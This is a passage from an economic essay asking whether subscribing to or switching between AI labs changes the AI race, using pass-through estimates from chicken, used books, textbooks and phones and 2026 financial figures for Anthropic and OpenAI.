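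If either lab can cause a disaster, helping the careful lab makes the world less safe, because the rival's carelessness matters even when it loses. If only the winner can cause one, helping the careful lab is slightly better, because that lab then wins more often. The first assumption seems closer to the present, when several labs have powerful models in use at once. The second fits a future in which one lab gets so far ahead that the others no longer matter.

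The evidence that real companies react like this is weak. The finding in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* about players who fell behind came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, and the players risked only their own payoffs.

### What this means for a customer choosing a lab

A subscriber who moves $240 from OpenAI to Anthropic changes the difference between their revenues by $480. Cancelling without subscribing elsewhere changes it by only $240, but also takes $240 from the industry. In these models, whether a switch raises or lowers risk depends on which company is already ahead. If revenue is a fair measure of strength, a customer who switched to Anthropic in 2024 helped the smaller company catch up, which would be dangerous according to *Racing to the Precipice*. Now that Anthropic has passed OpenAI in revenue, the same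 switch would widen Anthropic's lead and make the race safer.

A payment also differs from the subsidies that Jensen and colleagues study. In their examples, the favored lab gets its compute at half price, which changes how much it wants to buy. A gift of cash would change nothing in the model, because labs can always afford whatever compute is worth buying. A payment acts like a subsidy only when a lab is short of money, and a company with $131 billion on hand is not short of money, at least for now.

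It is also unclear how careful the more careful lab is. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the power to elect most of its directors. But Mowshowitz thinks this trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

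Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its central plan is to use AI to build better AI. Yet slowing down alone is one of the main things a customer might hope for from a careful lab. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the common rule's pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab, but it's a large one for a single company.

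A lab like this may be only somewhat more careful than its rivals, and Jensen and colleagues find that help can backfire in that case. The models therefore undermine the idea that switching to the more careful lab must make the race safer. But the result depends on quantities nobody has measured, so I wouldn't conclude that people should subscribe to the less careful lab instead.

Customers have a better chance of helping if they reward safe products rather than a particular company. Jensen and colleagues suggest that theta may be low, or even negative, when only safe systems do well in the market. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they thought them unsafe. A subscriber who moves from ChatGPT to Claude without explanation doesn't tell either company that safety was the reason, but a business that spends $10 million a year can write its safety requirements into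 the contract and tell the lab that lost the sale which ones it failed to meet.

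## How much of a withheld or indirect purchase reaches the producer

Isaacs and colleagues use an estimate that farms raise only 0.76 more chickens for each extra chicken people buy. The extra demand raises the price, so other people eat less chicken, which makes up the difference. When someone gives up chicken, the price falls slightly, and other people eat part of what that person no longer buys.

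Pass-through is the fraction of a change in one buyer's purchases that reaches the producer's output or revenue after prices and other buyers adjust. For an AI subscription, it could be close to 0 if another customer replaces the one who left, or it could be above 1. Much of the money people spend on AI also reaches a lab only through an employer, an app or a cloud company, which changes how much the lab gets.

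### Price and the other buyers

The elasticity of supply, Es, is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. The elasticity of demand, Ed, is the percentage by which the quantity demanded falls when the price rises by one percent, written here without its usual minus sign. In this example, a market trades Q units and one buyer stops buying x of them.

1. The price falls by a small fraction p.
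2. Other buyers respond by buying Ed × p × Q more units.
3. Producers respond by making Es × p × Q fewer.
4. The price settles when production has fallen by as much as total purchases: Es × p × Q = x − Ed × p × Q.
5. Solving for p gives p = x ÷ (Q × (Es + Ed)). Putting this into step 3 gives the fall in output, x × Es ÷ (Es + Ed).

So for each unit that the buyer withdraws:

fall in output = Es / (Es + Ed)

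For example, suppose farms sell a million chickens a week at $10 each, Es is 1.5 and Ed is 0.5, and some people buy 10,000 fewer chickens a week. The price falls by half a percent, to $9.95. Other people then buy 2,500 more chickens and farms raise 7,500 fewer, so pass-through is 0.75. If one person gives up one chicken, the formula also gives 0.75, but only as an expected effect, because no shop lowers its price by 0.0005 of a cent and producers change their plans only when demand crosses a threshold.

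If farms can't change their output, Es is zero and other people eat every chicken that the buyer gives up. This is roughly the case Budolfson describes, in which ranchers fill their grazing permits whatever the price. If farms can raise any number of chickens at the same cost, Es is very large and output falls by the full amount that the buyer gives up.

The farms' revenue falls by more than their output does. In the example, they lose about $125,000 of their $10 million revenue, although the people who gave up chicken had been spending only $100,000 on it. The rest of the loss comes from everyone else paying five cents less per bird. For each dollar that a buyer withdraws, revenue falls by (Es + 1) / (Es + Ed) dollars. The loss of revenue matters more for AI than for chicken. An animal activist cares how many birds farms raise, but someone worried about the AI race cares more about how much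 money OpenAI has left to build ChatGPT's successor than about how many questions ChatGPT answers.

### Estimates for meat, milk and eggs

The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated pass-through for six foods in their book *Compassion, by the Pound*. Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, gives the results from a draft of the book:

| If one person gives up | Total consumption falls by |
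|---|---|
| One pound of milk | 0.56 pounds |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 pounds |
| One pound of veal | 0.69 pounds |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 pounds |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 pounds |
| One egg | 0.91 eggs |

Norwood and Lusk thought the supply of beef, and to a lesser extent milk, responds weakly to price, while the supply of pork, and probably chicken and eggs, responds more strongly. If the numbers were calculated directly from the formula, egg farmers respond to a change in price about ten times as strongly as egg buyers do, but dairy farmers respond only about 1.3 times as strongly as milk buyers.

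These estimates may be too low for someone who gives up a food permanently. A farmer who has already bred a cow can't adjust much this year if the price of milk falls, but over ten years farms can close, expand or switch to another product. Supply is therefore usually more elastic in the long run, which brings pass-through closer to one.

Output can even fall by more than the purchase withheld. The forum discussion *How much does consumption affect production?* lists reasons why chicken might become more expensive to produce as the industry grows, such as limited farmland, and reasons why it might become less expensive, such as larger farms, research and favorable government policies. If costs fall as an industry grows, losing a customer makes the product more expensive for everyone else, and some of them buy less too. With a long-run supply elasticity of −3 and a demand elasticity (Ed) of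 0.5, output falls by 1.2 units for every unit withdrawn.

AI might be an industry of this kind. A lab pays to train a model once, however many people use it, so having more customers lowers the training cost per customer. But more demand for chips and electricity raises their cost, at least while they are scarce.

### When chips are scarce

Applying the formula to AI requires knowing how strongly people and businesses respond to the price of AI, how readily they switch labs, and how much more computing the labs could supply at a higher price, both within a few months and over several years. All of these elasticities are unknown.

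Business demand for AI as a whole may not depend much on price. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 pays Anthropic $100,000 a year, but that those customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. A 10 percent price change would therefore change their total expenses by less than 0.01 percent. Demand for any one lab's models could depend on price much more, because many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, haven't made multiyear commitments, and can try a rival. A lab in this position can replace a lost customer with a small price cut, but mostly by taking customers from other labs. Losing a customer would then reduce the lab's output by less than the elasticity for the whole industry suggests, and its rivals would bear part of the loss.

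A lab can't get many more chips within a few months, and it saves little by using fewer, because take-or-pay contracts oblige it to pay for a fixed amount of computing even if it doesn't use it. Some contracts are more flexible. According to Fried, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX as much as $3.1 billion a month for computing, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that compares charities for animals, studied a change in the demand for eggs by calculating the result for a range of elasticities. The same can be done for AI with invented values:

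| Es | Ed | Fall in output per unit withdrawn | Fall in revenue per $1 withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed capacity) | 0.5 | 0 | $2.00 |
| 0 (fixed capacity) | 2 | 0 | $0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | $1.25 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.43 | $0.71 |
| Very large | Any | 1 | $1.00 |

If a lab's capacity is fixed, losing a customer doesn't change how much computing it sells, because somebody else will use the chips. But the lab may still earn less, since it has to lower its price to attract the new customer.

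The $2 in the top row is unrealistic, though, because the formula assumes producers have to accept the market price, as a chicken farmer does, while labs set their own prices. No lab would cut its price for everybody to replace one customer if that cost it $2 for every dollar it had lost, when leaving the chips idle would cost it only $1.

In practice, the price of a basic subscription hardly changes. A lab that is short of chips adjusts its usage limits and speed instead, so when a subscriber leaves, the others get slightly more for the same $20 a month. The chips stay busy, but the lab loses the whole $240 a year unless it has been turning paying customers away and now accepts one.

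When a lab is short of chips, customers who pay by usage are easier to replace than subscribers. If a business that spends $10 million a year leaves, the lab can sell the same computing to other businesses whose requests it had been limiting, perhaps at the same price. The lab therefore probably loses less revenue when a large business leaves than when 42,000 subscribers who together pay the same amount do. Once the lab has chips to spare, it loses nearly the full payment in both cases.

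### Buying used books

Someone who wants a book but doesn't want to pay its publisher can buy a used copy. Whether this keeps money from the publisher depends on what other people do. The used copy may replace a new one, so the publisher loses a sale. But people may also be more willing to buy new books if they know they can resell them, in which case buying used indirectly supports the price of new copies.

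In April 2002 the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers complained to Amazon that its sales of used books would hurt sales of new ones. Jeff Bezos, who ran Amazon, replied that people who sold their old books had more to spend on new ones. *Internet Exchanges for Used Books* (Ghose, Smith and Telang, 2006) used 41,994 observations of 393 titles, collected on Amazon between 2002 and 2004, to estimate how much used copies reduced new sales.

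Amazon didn't publish its sales, so the researchers estimated them from each book's sales rank. They first checked that the rank ignored used copies. They bought five used copies of an obscure book, and a week later its rank was still about 600,000. Then they bought five new copies, and the next morning its rank was 4,647.

Ghose and colleagues followed each book title over time and compared sales of new copies with the price of the cheapest used copy. When the used price fell by 10 percent, new sales fell by only about 0.9 percent (a cross-price elasticity of 0.088). Used copies sold for about half the price of new ones, and from this gap they calculated that Amazon sold 4.63 million fewer new books a year than it would have without used copies. It sold about 29.7 million used books, so only 16 percent of these replaced a new one. The other 84 percent went to people who would not have paid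 the new price.

On these figures, publishers lost about $1.50 of gross profit for each used book sold, compared with nearly $10 earned on a new one. Three publishers said they hadn't changed their wholesale prices because of online used-book sales, so Ghose and colleagues didn't count any gain from higher resale values.

The 16 percent figure depends on a guess about how many used books Amazon sold. Used goods made up 23 percent of Amazon's sales across all products, and Ghose and colleagues assumed the same share for books, though they thought the true share might be higher. If it were 30 percent, only 11 percent of used sales would have replaced the sale of a new copy, and if it were 15 percent, 26 percent would have. They also used buyers' reactions to ordinary changes in used prices to estimate what would happen if used copies were no cheaper than new ones, but buyers might react differently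 to such a large change.

### Textbooks and resale value

The effect of resale is easier to see with textbooks, because students often sell them at the end of the semester. *Are Durable Goods Consumers Forward Looking?* (Chevalier and Goolsbee, 2005) studied sales of economics, biology and psychology textbooks from 1997 to 2001, using records from 1,698 colleges. College bookstores typically bought a book back for 50 percent of its new price and resold it for 75 percent. A student who bought a new textbook for $100 and sold it back for $50 therefore spent a net $50.

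But bookstores stopped buying the old edition when a new one came out. A student who expected this faced a true price of $100, though the cover price was the same. New editions almost never appeared in a book's first year and were most likely after two and a half years, so Chevalier and Goolsbee could compare students who could expect to resell a book with students who were unlikely to be able to.

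Students considered resale carefully. A 1 percent higher price reduced purchases of new copies by 0.9 percent if no new edition was coming, and by 3.7 percent if one was certain. The published version, Chevalier and Goolsbee's *Are Durable Goods Consumers Forward-Looking?* (2009), adds Amazon data on used-book prices that also fit this pattern.

Students who buy used textbooks help the publisher, because without them a new copy would lose all its resale value at the end of the semester. One more used buyer wouldn't raise the resale price, since bookstores set it at a fixed percentage. But the stores often sold out of used copies, and a student who bought the last one left someone else to buy a new copy or do without.

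### Phones and clothes

With phones, much of the effect comes from how long people keep them. Amatuni, Clemm and colleagues (2026), in *Second-hand smartphones reduce carbon emissions, yet shorter use times limit actual gains*, surveyed mostly American consumers and modeled how phones pass from their first owner to their last. They calculate that each used phone replaces only 0.40 of a new one, even though just 2 percent said they would have gone without a phone if they couldn't have bought a used one.

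A used phone replaces less than one new phone on average because people replace their phones sooner when they can sell the old one or buy the next one cheaply. With the used market, 100 users need about 31 new phones a year, and without it they would need about 37. If people had kept their phones just as long, each used phone would have replaced about one new one.

Estimates for clothes are higher. According to the EU Textiles Ecosystem Platform's *WRAP report publishes results for calculating displacement rates* (2025), the British organization WRAP found that buying five used garments prevents the purchase of about three new ones, and that repairing five prevents four. Depop's *Driving Change Together* reports that 68 percent of its customers' purchases in Britain replaced a new item, as did 64 percent in the United States and 72 percent in Australia. Depop runs a resale platform, so it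 benefits from a high number.

*Secondhand fashion consumers exhibit fast fashion behaviors despite sustainability narratives* (Peleg Mizrachi and Sharon, 2025) seems to contradict this. In a survey of 1,009 American consumers, people who spent more on used clothes also spent more on new ones, with a correlation of 0.58. Peleg Mizrachi and Sharon conclude that used clothes add to new purchases instead of replacing them. But people who love clothes will buy more of both, so the correlation would be positive even if each used shirt replaced a new one. Testing for replacement would require knowing what the same people would have bought without secondhand shops.

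### Why the results differ

The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The clothing rates appear to measure what buyers would otherwise have bought. The rate for phones would be about 98 percent if measured this way. Amatuni and colleagues get 40 percent because they also count how resale changes sellers' behavior and how soon buyers replace what they bought.

The products also differ. Almost everyone who buys a used phone needs a phone, but someone who pays $3 for a used novel may never have considered paying $20 for a new copy. A student who plans to sell a textbook in four months thinks about its resale value more than someone who buys a novel to keep.

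*Does the Circular Economy Grow the Pie?*, a paper about used smartphones, points out that buyers can also spend the money they save on other products, which cause harm of their own. *Rebound effects in circular business models* adds that buying used can ease people's consciences about buying a lot, and that resale gives frequent buyers of new clothes an easy way to get rid of clothes they no longer want.

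### Using AI without paying a lab

A subscription can't be resold, so nobody pays more for ChatGPT in the hope of reselling it, and the effect that Chevalier and Goolsbee found in textbooks doesn't arise. But people can use frontier AI without paying a lab themselves, and the effect on the lab again depends on who gets the money and what the user would otherwise have bought.

An employee who uses Claude at work pays nothing. If the employer pays by usage, every request adds to its bill, so the employee affects Anthropic's revenue much as if they were paying personally. If the employer has bought a fixed number of seats, one person's use doesn't affect the bill until the contract comes up for renewal and a manager checks how many seats people use. If an employee cancels a personal $20-a-month plan because the one at work is good enough, Anthropic loses $240 a year unless the employer's bill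 goes up, even if the employee uses Claude as much as before.

When someone subscribes to an app built on a lab's model, they pay the developer, and the developer pays the lab for computing. Suppose an app costs $20 a month, of which the app store keeps $3, the developer keeps $12 and the lab gets $5. Cancelling the app takes $5 a month from the lab, a quarter of what cancelling a $20 plan bought directly from the lab would. If the customer asks twice as many questions, the lab gets $10, although the price of the app stays the same. If the developer switches to another company's model, which the customer may never find out about, the lab gets nothing.

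### Buying through a cloud company

Many businesses buy access to Claude through a cloud marketplace, an online store run by the company that rents them computers. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Reuters' account of an earlier, confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus, relayed by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Amazon and Google handled 11 percent of the company's sales in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. Reuters calculated that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

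Of the $10 million that a business spends on Claude through one of these marketplaces, Anthropic would therefore keep about $8.4 million. If the business bought the same access directly at the same price, Anthropic would have $1.6 million more to spend. Its reported revenue would be the same either way, because it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense. Investors who value Anthropic by its revenue would therefore value the two purchases equally unless they also looked at the fees. OpenAI has told investors that this accounting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic has answered that it is following accounting rules.

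*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. If nearly half of that revenue came through cloud providers and they still kept 16 percent of their share, their fees were about $1.3 billion for the six months.

A business that buys Claude through Google's cloud also pays the parent company of one of Anthropic's main rivals. Buying directly from Anthropic avoids Google's fee, but Google still receives some of the money because Anthropic rents much of its computing from Google and other cloud companies. Rijo reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. A customer who chooses Claude over Gemini to weaken Google therefore deprives it of less than the price of a Gemini subscription.

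### Open-weight models and chips

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Someone who runs one on their own computer pays for electricity and hardware but usually pays the developer nothing. OpenAI loses $240 a year in revenue when a subscriber switches from ChatGPT to such a model, but it loses no revenue if the person using the model would never have paid for ChatGPT.

Open-weight models are like used books on Amazon, a cheaper alternative that hurts the original seller only to the extent that buyers treat the two as interchangeable. The cross-price elasticity between open-weight and frontier models is unknown, and there is no good reason to assume it matches the 0.088 figure for books. A used novel has the same text as a new one, but an open-weight model may be nearly as good as a frontier model for recipes and much worse for research. Labs can also lose revenue most easily on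 uses like recipes. For a business, a large difference in price may matter more than a small difference in quality, and Damodaran has already noticed some of Anthropic's customers moving to cheaper models.

Developers of some cheaper models may have paid a frontier lab before those models had any users. Fried reports that Anthropic's prospectus attributes 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who broke the company's rules. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The lab is paid for the questions, but it may lose far more if the new model takes its customers.

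A person who doesn't own a powerful enough computer can run an open-weight model on a rented chip. The rent goes to the chip's owner, which may be Google, Amazon, or a company that does no AI research. While chips are scarce, renting one also leaves the labs slightly less computing power at a slightly higher price. But higher rents encourage companies to make and install more chips, some of which the labs will use later. Renting a chip could therefore slow the labs a little this year and help them a little a few years from now.

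A used chip is more like a textbook. The buyer pays the previous owner, not the manufacturer, but a data center that can count on reselling its chips can afford to pay more for new ones. It may also replace them sooner, as people do with phones. If so, manufacturers would sell more new chips than if every used chip sold replaced the sale of a new one.

### Buying shares from another investor

Investors who bought new shares when Anthropic went public in November gave the company money. Anyone who has bought a share on the stock exchange since then has paid its previous owner, so Anthropic gets nothing from the sale.

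The company can still benefit indirectly. The first investors probably paid more for their shares because they knew they could sell them. A higher share price also lets the company raise more money the next time it sells shares, or attract staff by paying them partly in stock.

By a rough estimate from the formula, buying $240 of existing shares raises the company's market value by $240 divided by Ed, because the number of those shares is fixed and Es is therefore zero. If Ed is 1, the value rises by $240. If Anthropic then sold new shares worth 6.7 percent of the company, as it did in May, it would raise about $16 more than otherwise. It would raise about $80 more if Ed were 0.2, meaning that investors are very reluctant to sell when the price rises, and about $1.60 more if Ed were 10.

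All of these amounts are much smaller than the $240 that a subscriber pays directly. But people often put far more into shares than into subscriptions. With an Ed of 1, someone who bought and held $5,000 of Anthropic's shares would add about $335 to what the company raises in its next stock sale, which is more than the price of a year's subscription.

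## How revenue turns into computing power and research

A lab can spend a customer's payment on computing, spend it on staff and other costs, or save it. The best evidence on what labs do comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It filed a prospectus on October 26 and added its results for July to September in an amendment a week later. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, contains most of the numbers behind this table. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the operating profit for April to June, and the remaining figures follow from these:

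| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Spending on computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per $1 of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Revenue for the first half came to $16.3 billion. (An early estimate for the third quarter was $16.8 billion.)

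From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. From the first quarter to the second, computing costs rose by only 32 cents per extra dollar. We can't infer from either number how much computing an extra dollar of revenue causes, because more computing also increases revenue. A lab short of chips can sell more as soon as it gets more chips.

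Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94 billion of it came from changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, not much less than the $141 billion or so it had raised since it began. So customers, rather than investors, have paid for most of Anthropic's computing so far. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have bought less computing without them, since it could have used its savings.

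### How much of the computing goes to research

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on delivering its products to customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. This is 27 percent of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing, which matches the ceiling Gan calculated. At least 73 percent, or $6.5 billion, therefore went to research, free users and the work of Anthropic's own staff. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing alone can't be right, because it exceeds the $8.9 billion total. It probably includes researchers' salaries and other research costs.

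Epoch AI, a research group on AI trends, used press reports to break down Anthropic's spending for 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, or 42 percent of its total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

Not all research computing makes models more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that lawmakers or labs could use to limit AI development. The definition excludes narrowly defined safety research and product development, and counts most doubtful cases as capabilities work. The share of Anthropic's computing that drives the race could be well below 73 percent under a definition like this. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor the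 allocation.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. On average, about $140 of a $240 subscription went to computing. If the first-half split still applied, at most $38 of this paid for serving customers, and about $100 paid for research, free users and staff use. The other $100 of the subscription went to salaries and everything else. But Anthropic wouldn't hire fewer people because one subscriber left, so the effect of losing $240 could be quite different from the average.

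### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic rents most of its computing power under multi-year contracts. Many are take-or-pay, so it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion on these terms, but it pays only as they deliver the capacity.

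Published totals for all of Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they include different kinds of contract and because Anthropic kept signing new ones. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, is based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) uses the public version, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) uses the first amendment.

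| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Future purchases of cloud computing from its main partners | Kahn |
| At least $518 billion | Planned infrastructure spending over a decade with six partners | KSL |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion of purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
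| About $800 billion | A rounded total from the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones and leases that haven't started | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | An update of the $895.4 billion, eight days later | EconoTimes |

Anthropic's payments are due over many years. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 (including that first year), and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first year's $70.7 billion is 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its third-quarter rate, so the company has already arranged a large expansion.

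Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $80 billion in October. If revenue stayed at that level, the company would take in about $340 billion by the end of 2030. That is $112 billion less than the commitments due by then, even before staff pay is counted. Anthropic therefore needs revenue growth or more outside money to meet those commitments.

### Why a lost sale changes little this year

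If 42,000 subscribers who together pay $10 million a year left Anthropic tomorrow, the company would still have the same chips and owe the same rent for them. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September would cover the next year's commitments almost twice over, even if it had no customers. Nolan puts the total, including an available credit line, at $146.6 billion.

Anthropic has since received most of the about $81 billion raised in its share sale. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed two days before trading began, lists 825 million shares for sale, 801 million of them from the company and the rest from existing shareholders.

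Lenders have also financed computing power for Anthropic before its sales could support it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the funding for a $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion.

1. A new company, set up for this one deal, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion from investors.
2. It uses the money to buy chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
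3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the loans.

Lenders charged 8.5 percent interest on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't guarantee, and 5.75 percent on most of the rest. Other investors lent $15.2 billion to build five data centers, and Google guaranteed part of the rent. Much of the money was in place before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of computing in the near term.

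Suppliers sometimes also lend Anthropic the money to lease chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an arrangement in which Broadcom's loans pay for chip leases and the interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic doesn't need to pay cash yet.

This evidence supports Brendan Long's claim that paying for AI adds no resources to its development, at least for the next year or so. Lenders made these loans more because of guarantees from much larger companies and hopes for later sales than because of subscriptions at the time. A subscriber who leaves now reduces Anthropic's savings by $240, with almost no effect on its computing power.

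### How today's sales affect later orders

The case is weaker for the contracts that Anthropic has yet to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue that computing will bring in, EconoTimes reports. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. So it plans around a forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects sales to beat about nine times out of ten.

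Even a cautious forecast probably starts from current revenue. Suppose it has revenue doubling in two years. If a customer pays $240 less a year, the forecast falls by $480. If Anthropic plans to spend 58 cents of each dollar on computing, its order for computing power falls by about $280. This is only an expected effect, because the order would change in steps, but it comes years after the sale and can be larger than the sale.

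The timing of Anthropic's orders fits this account. Amodei said that rapid growth had sharply increased the need for computing, according to a New York Times report quoted in Parekh's *AI*. From May to October 2026, after its revenue had multiplied, the company signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. But better models could have caused both the sales and the orders, so the timing doesn't prove that sales drove the orders.

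Anthropic also changes its plans more often than the size of its contracts suggests. Its commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its prospectus and the first amendment to it. If decisions of a few billion dollars come up this often, the revenue thresholds for making them may be close together compared with the uncertainty in revenue, and a subscriber's expected effect would be close to an average share.

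The third-quarter results contain stronger evidence of small adjustments. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing costs for the quarter, on computing under short-term commitments, which costs much more than computing ordered years ahead. Amodei's caution helps explain this, because a company that orders for the 10th percentile will usually run short and can then rent more at the last minute. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated demand while OpenAI bet more heavily on growth.

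A lab rents more computing power at the last minute mostly because of the load on its chips. A heavy Claude user creates a need for extra chips, while a subscriber who pays the same $240 but rarely opens Claude does not. Anthropic may also have rented some of the extra capacity for its researchers.

This flexibility may not last. Anthropic is arranging its own data centers, for which it will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. It expects them to replace short-term computing at a lower cost. Its orders would then be larger and less frequent, so one user's payment would be more likely to have no effect.

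According to Rijo, one contract lets Google make $30 billion of funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Such a target is a threshold like those philosophers imagine for chicken purchases. Suppose the whole $30 billion depended on one annual revenue target, and revenue was forecast to land exactly on that target, with a standard deviation of $10 billion. A $240 subscription would then have a 1 in 104 million chance of securing the money, or about $290 in expected funding. If forecast revenue were $20 billion above the target, the expected funding would be about $40. Both figures would overstate the effect if Anthropic could get the money elsewhere.

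### What large customers can do

About 40 million of Anthropic's customers each paid less than $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they accounted for 26 percent of revenue, an average of about $230 each, which is close to the $240 yearly price of the $20-a-month plan. The other 74 percent came from just over 11,900 larger customers, about 250 of which paid more than $10 million each.

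Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25 percent of its $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months. They paid about $8.3 billion in total, an average of $1.66 billion each, or $2.2 billion each at an annual rate. Anthropic's dependence on them seems to be declining. The top five brought in 21 percent of revenue in the third quarter, which implies about 29 percent in the first half if they were the same five companies.

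Large customers have influence partly because many of their contracts let them reduce or stop their usage with little or no notice. Sacra says that Spellbook, which sells AI for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. OpenAI also seems to worry about losing large customers. It reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article about OpenAI's slowing growth.

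Anthropic offers businesses lower prices if they commit to spending a minimum amount for several years. By the end of September it had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, up from $10.8 billion in June. That is less than a fifth of the $70.7 billion it has to pay for computing and infrastructure over the following year. A business worried about the race can therefore make a difference while remaining a customer. If it spends $10 million a year but declines to commit to that amount for three years, Anthropic has $30 million less in guaranteed revenue when it decides how much computing to order.

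The discounts reduce what the lab earns. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts together lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, the amount 2.5 million subscribers pay in a year. No single business caused this, but businesses that compare prices and threaten to switch help keep prices low.

A lab that loses a large customer early may lose much more than that customer's current spending, because the spending might have grown. Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900 percent, which means that existing customers now spend about nine times as much, on average, as they did a year earlier, though spending can't keep growing ninefold every year.

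### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI depends more on outside money than Anthropic does. It will use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it expected at the start of the year, and expects to use another $40 billion in 2027. Meanwhile, its revenue growth has stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's plans. The shortfall is about $12.5 billion a year, equal to what 52 million subscribers would pay at $20 a month.

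OpenAI's case shows what happened when sales missed a forecast by far more than one customer could cause. The company cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had about $11 billion of that by November 6, according to Huxiu. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter. That loss must also worry investors, so slower sales aren't the only possible reason for their hesitation. None of these reports describes OpenAI cutting its orders for computing. A source told Forlini that the company had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for roughly three years at next year's planned rate of spending.

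If investors become reluctant, OpenAI will find it harder to replace a lost dollar than a lab whose customers cover its costs. At a burn rate of $40 billion a year, losing $240 makes OpenAI's money run out about 0.19 seconds sooner. Ordinary subscribers probably matter more to OpenAI's finances than to Anthropic's. If ChatGPT's more than 100 million paying users pay $20 a month on average, they provide about $24 billion a year, nearly half of OpenAI's revenue. Subscriptions brought in only 21 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

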